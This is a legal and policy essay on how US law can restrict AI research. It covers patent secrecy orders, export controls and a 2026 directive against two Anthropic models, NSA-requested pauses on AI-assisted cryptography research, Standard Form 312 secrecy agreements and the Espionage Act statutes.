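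Patent office staff first screen new applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, so an inventor cannot check whether it includes a new training method. The most recent edition the public can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, an article by Nestor, a law student.

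If an application matches the list, the patent office sends it to the agencies that might be interested. The USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025) explains that the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an agency thinks disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The House committee noted that this standard is looser than the one for classification by executive order, and that the heads of defence agencies had delegated the decision far down the ranks.

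There are three types of secrecy order. The mildest is for information already subject to export controls, and lets the inventor file in certain foreign countries. The second requires that people handle classified information in an application like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers everything else. While an order lasts, the patent office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent, though its examiners may still decide whether the invention qualifies for one. The inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention must not disclose it without permission.

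A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The House committee gave the example of radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron made for a military aircraft. The air force declassified the tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until 1975.

The inventor can petition the patent office to lift or modify the order, or to permit particular disclosures. The office forwards the petition to the defence agency to decide. If the inventor loses, they can appeal to the secretary of commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or allow a disclosure.

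An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The patent attorney Hansen (2026) notes in *Your patent sucks* that no court can simply lift the order, although inventors can claim compensation for the harm it caused and for the government's use of the invention, first from the agency and then in court. But an inventor who was never allowed to sell an invention will struggle to prove what it would have earned.

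The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It found only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders, and the department had rejected ten of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a 2015 settlement with the air force in which the inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic received $63,000. An AI developer might do even worse, since a training method can be obsolete before the secrecy order is first renewed.

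Inventors cannot avoid the review by applying abroad. If an invention was made in the United States, they need a foreign filing licence to apply in another country before they file in the United States or within six months afterwards. A US application counts as a request for a licence. Someone who files abroad without a licence can lose the right to a US patent, although the patent office can grant one retroactively if the failure to get it was a mistake. An AI company with laboratories in California and London would therefore need to track where each invention was made.

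### How often the government uses these orders

According to Hansen, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Most were old orders that agencies had renewed. Officials imposed 18 new ones that year on private inventors, whose inventions had no government support. The patent office calls these "John Doe" orders.

The number of secrecy orders in force has risen from 5,792 in 2018, but the number of new private orders has not. The Federation of American Scientists reported 43 new private orders for 2018, and its *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 21 for 2020, 29 for 2021, 1 for 2022, 25 for 2023 and none for 2024. The total number of new orders jumped to 356 in 2024, so the growth came entirely from inventions in which the government already had some interest.

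Nestor calculates that private orders affect fewer than 0.003% of patent applications. The published figures show which agencies requested orders, but not how many orders concern AI. The NSA, which might be expected to care most about AI that breaks into networks, requested only two between 2020 and 2024.

The best-known secrecy orders on private inventions concerned cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a data encryption device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received another that spring for a cheap voice scrambler that he and three partners hoped to sell to the public. Both orders followed requests from the NSA. Davida's university protested, Nicolai went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

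These cases are a fairly close parallel to AI. Cryptography had been a government speciality, but academics and small companies had begun to make discoveries that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. The two inventors won through publicity rather than in court, so they set no legal precedent. Their success depended on being able to tell people that they were under an order, and an inventor with less support or a more alarming invention might have stayed quiet. After they won, the NSA tried to persuade researchers to submit their papers for voluntary review.

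### Why most AI developers can avoid patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications. If a developer never files one, the patent office has nothing to screen, and it has no power to search laboratories for inventions. The director of the NSA said in 1979 that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

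This suits AI companies, which can keep their weights and best training methods as trade secrets without applying for anything. Academics usually want to publish, and can do so without a patent. Even someone who wants a patent can often publish first, because US law lets inventors apply within a year of disclosing an invention. Nestor argues that reforms in force since 2013 have made this easier and the Act less effective. Many other countries are stricter about publication before filing, so a company that wants patents worldwide still has good reason to file first.

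If a company files a patent application, a secrecy order can cover only what the application contains. If the application described a way of training models to find software flaws, an order could prevent the company from describing the method to anyone else, even a new employee. It is less clear whether the company could keep selling a model trained that way. Customers do not usually learn how a model was trained, so the company could argue that selling it does not disclose the method, but it would be wise to ask for a permit first.

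### Whether Congress should make more AI work secret from birth

Zhang and Henderson want the government to say when a model would count as born secret under the existing nuclear law. Congress could go further and extend the idea to other dangerous capabilities. A method for designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid, for instance, would then be secret as soon as a model produced it. The best argument for this is that nobody can recall an open model after its release, and people may have made thousands of copies before officials notice the danger and respond.

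The main constitutional objection is that such a law would be a prior restraint on people's own work. Nestor objects to patent secrecy on this ground, arguing that if the government could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified documents, it is hard to see why it should be able to silence a private inventor whose information never came from the government. The House committee found in 1980 that nobody had tested the Invention Secrecy Act in court under the First Amendment, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) still knew of no such challenge to a secrecy order on a private invention.

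Nestor accepts that some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify a restraint. A working recipe for a weapon is a good candidate, because its harm is much more specific than that of an embarrassing history of a war. Most AI research is not like this. A benchmark score, or a general method that makes models better at reasoning, might eventually contribute to a disaster, but so might many things that people are free to publish.

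A law of this kind would also have to give people fair warning. Someone who writes about how to build a nuclear weapon knows it, but "dangerous AI capability" has no clear boundary, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they have released it. A student could create a secret without realising it, then commit a crime by posting the model online. Congress could partly solve this problem by punishing only people who had reason to expect harm, as the Atomic Energy Act does. But it would then rely on developers to recognise a danger that government experts might disagree about.

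A fairer rule would require a written decision by a senior official, as in the SILEX case, and give the developer quick access to a judge who could hear the evidence in private. The information would no longer be secret from birth, so the government would sometimes act too late, but the developer would know what they were forbidden to say and have a specific decision to challenge. Nestor suggests that inventors should also be able to bring their constitutional claims after an order ends, since otherwise the government can avoid a ruling by lifting the order.

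Even a law that is constitutional might not keep AI work secret for long. The injunction against *The Progressive* failed because an amateur had worked out much the same thing, and far more people work on AI than ever studied hydrogen bombs as a hobby. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus on later steps towards a weapon. Governments can do this with nuclear weapons because a builder still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Someone with a model that can break into computer networks needs only a computer, so keeping the model secret matters more, though it is also less likely to succeed.

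## Export controls and requested pauses on AI research

The US government can also restrict AI work that it cannot classify, either through export controls or by asking a company to stop, which takes no legal power. In 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and, according to several news reports, asked three companies to pause research on cryptography.

### Deemed exports and open research

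The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover deemed exports as well as shipments and files sent abroad. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A conversation or a look at a colleague's screen can be a release. The release counts as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, showing controlled code in San Francisco to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

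Under US export controls, permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign, but engineers on work visas do. Releasing technology to a foreign person is illegal only if the technology needs a licence for that person's country and the employer does not have one. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Two exclusions keep most university research outside these rules. The first covers published information, meaning anything the public can get and freely pass on. It also covers a manuscript sent to a journal or a foreign co-author with the aim of publishing it. The second covers fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish. A sponsor may check a draft for patentable inventions or its own confidential data, but the researchers lose the exclusion if they accept other limits on publication for commercial or national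 security reasons.

AI companies benefit less from the export control exclusions for published information and fundamental research. A model that anyone can download counts as published, but the weights of a closed model do not, and much of the research behind closed models is proprietary. How the rules apply to weights is also unclear, because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that listed the weights of the most advanced closed models as controlled technology. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

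### How an order to one company works

The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also tell a single company that a particular product, destination or customer requires a licence. An official can do this orally, as long as a written notice follows within two working days, and the department does not have to publish the notice. In August 2022 it used this power to require the chipmaker Nvidia to get a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The public found out because Nvidia told its shareholders. The department issued a general rule in October.

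The company can apply for a licence or argue with the department, but must comply in the meantime. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. To sue, a company would therefore have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic received an order of this general kind on 12 June 2026. It had to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic had released Fable widely earlier that month. Mythos was more capable, and the company had let few customers use it because of the risk it posed to computer security.

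The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It presumably had no quick way to check every customer's nationality.

The government cited a potential security issue, which Anthropic said did not justify the order. The day before, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An unnamed US official later confirmed to the Associated Press that a model had found vulnerabilities in such systems. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the tests led to the directive.

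More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them already used other models for the same work. This is a serious objection to an order aimed at one company, because if foreign attackers could get similar help elsewhere, the order mainly took a tool away from defenders.

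Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (October 2026) identifies export control as the legal basis and calls the result a licensing system in practice. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made government testing of advanced models voluntary.

The directive seems to go further than the ordinary deemed export rule. Someone who types questions into a model does not usually learn its weights or source code, so it is hard to say what technology the company has released to them. The government could argue that the answers convey controlled technology, for instance when a model explains how to attack a particular system. That would justify blocking some answers, but it is a weaker reason to bar every foreigner from using the models, even for harmless tasks. The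 models were available again in under three weeks, which left little time for a court to consider these questions.

Such an order could be harder on a company's foreign staff than on its customers. Unless it made an exception for employees, an engineer on a visa could not use a model she had helped to train. If it also covered the underlying technology, her managers would have to keep her out of the code, the test results and some meetings until they had a licence for her. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents, but the order would cover them if officials used "foreign nationals" in its everyday sense. The company could not solve the problem by hiring only citizens, because US employment law generally forbids this unless the law or a government contract requires it.

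### The cryptography pauses of late 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, payments and websites. Researchers test it by trying to break it, and in 2026 AI models became very good at helping them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They did not mention a pause or any request for one.

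Government officials have confirmed even less. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a written statement in which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation with the companies essential to national security. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Grubbs (2026), a University of Michigan cryptographer, writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies and denied trying to slow technological progress. An agency could ask for a halt to one kind of research and still truthfully deny trying to slow progress in general.

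Reports of the pauses rely on unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused its work.

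VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He traced the private talks back to the summer. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams that cooperated with the agency. Several newsrooms therefore reported much the same story, so some kind of request is likely, although they may have shared some sources.

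Geo News again relies on the two anonymous sources for its report that the NSA has shown the companies draft rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit how far customers could use their models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

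Anthropic has already introduced a similar limit on customers. On 8 December it barred people from using Claude to crack encryption, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. The new policy, as quoted by Grubbs, prohibits developing new ways to break widely used cryptography or solving the mathematical problems that its security depends on. It applies to every customer, including those in a programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but conceded that it might block some legitimate work in number theory and in the design of new cryptography.

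Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the NSA's legal authority for any of this unclear. None of the laws described so far gives the agency a general power to stop private mathematical research. However, a company can agree to a request without an order, and it might do so because it shares the agency's concerns or wants to avoid what happened to Anthropic in June.

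In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission could not suppress books by sending distributors "advice" backed by hints of prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may persuade but not coerce. Anyone using these rulings to challenge a requested pause would have to show that officials made a threat. A company on good terms with the NSA is unlikely to bring such a case, and its researchers might never see its correspondence with the agency.

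### How researchers could lose access to their own results

One of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be unable to read it. The government control test makes this harder, since officials cannot classify a discovery just because a company reports it. But a foreign researcher could still lose access in several ways.

Suppose a French mathematician on a work visa uses an AI company's internal model to find a weakness. The results belong to her employer, which can move her files to a restricted folder the same afternoon. Its ordinary power over its trade secrets lets it do this without a clearance rule. If she tells anyone outside the company, she may breach her employment contract.

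The company might then agree to continue the research for the NSA under a classified contract. Officials could classify the new work, including any improved version of her method, though not her original result. She would need a clearance to read the new work, and the US normally gives clearances only to citizens. Non-citizens can get limited access, but this is rare.

Export controls could exclude a foreign employee of a US company from research that isn't classified. The control list already includes systems designed for code-breaking and the technology for developing them. An existing exception lets US companies share much encryption technology with their own foreign employees, but officials could narrow it or write to the company directly. A colleague who explained the latest results to her would then be making a deemed export, and she would be making an ordinary export if she took her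 notes home to Paris.

A company that agrees to a voluntary review could also make its researchers' legal position worse. If it lets the NSA decide what it may publish, its research no longer counts as fundamental research, and export controls can then restrict its staff's work that the exclusion for fundamental research might have protected.

### The dispute over academic cryptography

The NSA had a similar dispute with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s. In July 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming conference might break the arms export rules. Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than students.

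Officials had little legal power to restrict private cryptography research. President Carter's 1978 order on classification did not allow them to classify private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. The Justice Department advised the White House the same year that using the arms export rules to license privately developed cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

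Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, turned to persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who objected could take the matter to an advisory committee, but would still be free to publish regardless of the advice. George Davida, a group member who had fought off a secrecy order in 1978, dissented.

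Some researchers submitted papers for review, and academic cryptography kept growing. In January 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, told scientists they should accept similar reviews in other fields, including computing, or risk harsher laws, but no general scheme followed.

The scheme depended on authors being free to refuse, and company employees were less free to do so. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, wrote a paper on encryption while working for Xerox. The NSA objected, and Xerox withheld the paper. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

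Merkle's case is closer to the 2026 pauses than the university cases are, because the agency dealt with the employer and not the author. But the review scheme was public, applied to finished papers, and allowed an appeal, whereas the reported 2026 requests were private and concerned whether the research should happen at all. A limit on commercial models would also affect academics who had not agreed to any restrictions. Grubbs writes that models have already refused to help colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier.

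### Source code as speech

Two cases in the 1990s tested whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of a program he had written. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials had told Junger that he could export a printed book chapter containing code but would need a licence to post the same code electronically.

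In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for proper court review. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final decision on them.

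In Junger v. Daley (April 2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that standard.

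These rulings give good protection to researchers who publish results in words, equations or readable code, but much less to those who publish model weights. People don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and the Bernstein panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the nearest equivalent. In 2001, another appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that even object code can count as speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because of what the program did. A court could easily take the same view of weights that help people break into networks.

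A developer who wants to release weights could still argue that they are a scientific result that other researchers study and build on. This argument is stronger for a small research model than for one valued mainly for the useful work it does. The Bernstein panel's objections to the procedure might help more, because a restriction that lets officials delay publication indefinitely and without a clear standard is suspect even when the government has a good reason to worry.

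Both men also wanted to publish and were willing to sue. The companies in the 2026 dispute have chosen to keep their methods private, so they are unlikely to produce the case that would settle these questions.

### Who should decide about dangerous research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's role. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him calling cryptography "such a huge national security issue" that he expects the government to set the plan and the rules. He argues mainly that somebody has to decide who learns of a weakness first, when the public finds out, and how to check the replacement algorithms, and he thinks the government was right to claim those decisions. A single company cannot easily make them for every bank, phone network and military that depends on the same mathematics.

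According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the companies' results. This is the best reason to pause the research rather than just delay publication, since unpublished results can still be stolen.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort is bound to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Altman expects many models around the world to become good enough at mathematics to find serious flaws, which lends some support to Soghoian's view. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those figures are right, a pause could use up most of the American lead before the companies had learned much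 from it.

Soghoian also doubts that the NSA is the right agency to see findings first, because it both protects communications and intercepts them. He told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives two historical reasons for the same doubt. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which it would hold the keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over a standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the US standards agency later withdrew. Independent researchers could examine the Clipper design and publish its flaws, but this kind of check would be much harder if only cleared people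 were allowed to do such work.

The two sides disagree less about keeping a particular unrepaired weakness secret. Castro supports responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding details now. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so a delay of some months would give them time to do so. Stopping the search for weaknesses is harder to justify, because they are in mathematics that has been in use for years, and an attacker who finds one will not announce it. Grubbs adds that engineers need the same models to work out which systems are vulnerable and to design replacements, so a broad ban could slow the repairs that the NSA has told everyone to hurry.

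## What a secrecy agreement forbids and how breaches are punished

A researcher who signs a secrecy agreement cannot later withdraw from it, whereas a company that pauses research at the government's request can, in principle, resume. In the US this agreement is usually Standard Form 312, which people must sign before they receive classified information. It is a contract, so the government enforces it through civil courts and personnel decisions. Prison sentences come from separate criminal statutes, several of which also apply to people who never signed an agreement.

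### Standard Form 312

Signers cannot negotiate the terms. According to ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which dates from an earlier edition of the form, agencies may not accept a copy whose wording the signer has changed. People can ask for a reasonable time to consider the agreement. Anyone who refuses to sign gets no access to classified information and may lose a job that depends on that access.

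Clause 1 defines what the signer must protect. It covers classified information, marked or unmarked, including spoken information. An engineer who hears in a secret briefing that a model can blind a certain radar is therefore bound even though nobody marked the remark as classified. The clause also covers information that meets the standards for classification while an official is still deciding whether to classify it, but not information that someone might decide to classify later.

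The signer acknowledges a security briefing in clause 2. The main promise, in clause 3, is never to divulge classified information unless the signer has either officially verified that the government authorised the recipient to have it or obtained written permission from the responsible agency. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

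According to ISOO, signers are liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was classified or awaiting a classification decision, and that their action could lead to its unauthorised disclosure. "Pure speculation" that something might be classified is not enough to make them liable.

Clause 4 states that a signer who breaches the agreement can lose their clearance and their job, and that the breach may also be a crime. The government cannot dismiss a private company's employee, but it can revoke the employee's clearance and stop the company from using them on classified projects. It can also end the contract or seek damages from the company. A researcher whose employer does mostly secret work would probably still lose their job.

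Under clause 5, the signer assigns to the government all earnings from any disclosure that breaks the agreement. The clause covers "royalties, remunerations, and emoluments" of every kind, most obviously book royalties and speaking fees. The government could arguably also claim a founder's profits from a start-up that revealed a classified training method to its customers. Clause 6 lets the government ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance.

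Under clause 7, the classified information a signer receives remains the government's property or under its control. The signer must return classified material on demand or when the job ends. Clause 8 makes the obligations last for life unless an authorised official releases the signer in writing. However, they end for any information that officials declassify, and a signer can request a declassification review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard Forms* requires agencies to keep each signed form for 50 years.

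The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 requires federal secrecy agreements to state that they do not override existing whistleblower protections, including the rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general. These rights protect reports made through authorised channels, but they do not allow a signer to give classified information to a newspaper, however serious the wrongdoing.

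### What special access programmes add

People who join a special access programme sign a further agreement. The Department of Defense, now the Department of War, uses these programmes for its most sensitive information about advanced systems, capabilities and technologies. Its rules also bind contractors and consultants. The department's *Special Access Program Indoctrination Agreement* (2000) creates separate obligations for the programme's information, and such agreements commonly add prepublication review.

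A colleague with the same clearance and the same Form 312 on file may still be outside a researcher's programme. If the programme's existence is classified, even asking whether the colleague belongs to it could be a disclosure, so the researcher has to check with the programme's security staff. Signers may usually keep a copy of their Form 312, but ISOO makes an exception for the rare case in which a signature on it would reveal a classified relationship.

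### The criminal statutes

No single US law makes every unauthorised disclosure of classified information a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), prosecutors choose from overlapping statutes depending on what the person disclosed, to whom, and with what intent. The table lists the main ones. Sections 793, 794 and 798 belong to the Espionage Act, which Congress first passed in 1917. In the table, "defence information" means information relating to the national defence. Most of the offences carry fines as well as prison.

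| Statute | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(a)–(c) | Gathering, copying or receiving defence information | Intent or reason to believe it is to be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation; a recipient must also know, or have reason to believe, that someone broke the Act to get it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d)–(e) | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it, or wrongly keeping it | Wilfulness; for information that is not in a document or object, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
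| 18 U.S.C. 793(f) | Letting defence information be lost, stolen or removed, or failing to report this | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the loss | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794(a) | Giving defence information to a foreign government, or to its agents or citizens | Intent or reason to believe it is to be used to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life; death in some cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes, cryptographic systems or communications intelligence | Knowledge and wilfulness | 10 years |
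| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Removing classified material, by government staff, contractors or consultants | Knowledge, and intent to keep it in an unauthorised place | 5 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe it will be used that way | 10 years |
| 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Disclosing Restricted Data, by current or former government staff, contractors or licensees | Knowledge of the disclosure, and at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

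Under the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, the death penalty is available for a section 794 offence that led to the death of a US agent or directly concerned certain subjects, including nuclear weapons, cryptographic information and major weapons systems. An offence involving a secret model for breaking codes could plausibly qualify. Section 794 also covers disclosures to any foreign citizen, but it requires intent or reason to believe that the information is to be used against the US or for a foreign nation. An indiscreet remark to a French colleague at an AI laboratory would not meet that requirement.

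Section 793(d) and (e) treat documents and objects more strictly than information in someone's head, because a prosecutor who charges a person with passing on a document does not have to show that the person had reason to expect harm. A file of model weights is probably a document, or at least an "instrument", while an explanation of how to train the model is information. An engineer who copied the weights would then be easier to convict than one who described the training method aloud, even if the description was more useful to a rival.

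Prosecutions for carelessness are rare. The Congressional Research Service found only one civilian charge of gross negligence since 2000, against a former FBI agent who pleaded guilty to making false statements. Military courts had convicted at least two people for it, one of whom had packed classified material in a gym bag with his personal belongings and did not report it after finding it there. In 2018, Congress raised the maximum prison term for removing classified documents under section 1924 from one year to five, according to the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023).

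Actual sentences vary widely. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave notebooks containing secrets to his biographer, pleaded guilty under section 1924 in 2015 and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. His sentence exceeded the ten-year maximum for one offence because he had admitted six. Teixeira's case is probably the better warning for AI researchers, since nobody abroad was paying him and he had mostly been showing off to friends.

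Attempted disclosure is also prosecuted. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a Defense Intelligence Agency employee who offered secrets to a foreign country and left them at a drop site that the FBI had set up. Prosecutors also pursue leaks to the press. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who had allegedly read intelligence reports unrelated to his work and passed information to a journalist (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, 2026).

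The U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* gives the government ten years to bring charges for non-capital offences under sections 793 and 794, compared with five for most federal crimes. In October, prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over an alleged leak to the *New York Times* a decade earlier. His lawyers maintain his innocence and want the case dismissed, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

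### National defence information

Sections 793 and 794 cover information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read this phrase broadly to include the armed forces and related "activities of national preparedness". A jury decides whether particular information qualifies. The government must show that disclosure was at least potentially damaging to the US or useful to a foreign government, and courts have generally also required the government to have kept the information closely held.

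Classification therefore does not prove the crime, and the crime can occur without it. A contractor's unmarked notes on a targeting model's weaknesses could be defence information, while an embarrassing memo that an official wrongly stamped Secret might not be. In practice, though, courts defer to the government's view of what would cause damage. In the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge reasoned that a trained, cleared person can largely infer the danger from the classification itself.

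Section 793 has no equivalent of the government control test, but it would still be hard to apply to a powerful model built by someone with no government ties, mainly because section 793(d) and (e) punish disclosure only to people "not entitled to receive" the information. The statute does not define that phrase, and in *United States v. Morison* (1988) an appeals court relied on the classification system to give it meaning. If the government has never restricted a model, it is hard to see who would not be entitled to receive it.

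Section 798 applies only to classified information, which it defines as anything a US agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons. The definition does not mention ownership, so the NSA might want to apply it to an AI company's discoveries about encryption, but it would need authority from another law or rule to designate private work. Section 798 punishes disclosure and does not give any agency that power.

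### Three hard examples

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a secret government model can break into a certain phone network. A researcher who signed Form 312 and helped build the model wants to talk about the article. According to ISOO, the researcher would make a new disclosure by spreading the information further or confirming that it is accurate, unless an official has confirmed that it is no longer classified. ISOO does not count merely quoting a public source as a new disclosure. The researcher should not correct errors either, because someone who denies only the false reports reveals which ones are true.

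A criminal case would be harder to prove, because the government must show that it kept the information closely held. But an earlier leak does not necessarily defeat the charge. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), an appeals court reasoned that the government's assessments have special value to foreign powers even if similar facts are already public. An insider's confirmation that a rumour is true has much the same value.

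Suppose a researcher published a method for finding software flaws, then got a clearance and learned that the NSA had classified the same method. Signing the form does not make her earlier work government property, because clause 7 covers the classified information she gets through her access. She can presumably still cite her paper and teach what is in it. But she now knows that the government's version is classified, which she had no reason to suspect before she signed. If she tells a class that the method works especially well on a particular network, she may be disclosing something she learned from the NSA. She would be wise to give the agency a dated list of what she already knows before she starts work, and to ask in writing what she may still say.

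The hardest situation is when a researcher learns a secret at work and later derives it again from public papers. Courts have been fairly protective of people who use public sources. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled them from information that anyone could lawfully obtain. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a case about a former CIA officer, another court accepted that secrecy agreements like his do not cover information from public sources.

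It is hard to prove that the derivation was independent. A person who already knows the answer knows which papers to read and which experiments to skip, and even an honest researcher may not be able to tell how much the secret helped. It would be safer for an uncleared colleague to do the work without any hints, although suggesting the topic could itself be a hint. Independent work does not help with Restricted Data, which may be secret even if someone works it out entirely from public sources.

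### People who never signed

Outsiders who never signed a secrecy agreement or held a clearance cannot be punished for breach of contract or lose a clearance. Section 1924 and the $12,500 fine for disclosing Restricted Data do not apply to them directly either. Most of the Espionage Act sections in the table do apply, as does section 2274 of the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for anyone who acquires such data intending to injure the US or help a foreign nation. General laws also prohibit stealing government property and breaking into computers to obtain classified information.

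An AI developer could break these laws without looking for secrets. Suppose someone anonymously sends her a model that an agency trained on intelligence reports. If she realises what it is and wilfully keeps it, she may be breaking section 793(e), which requires anyone with unauthorised possession of defence material to hand it to an official entitled to receive it. Posting the model online would be much riskier, while reading a news article about it would carry almost no risk.

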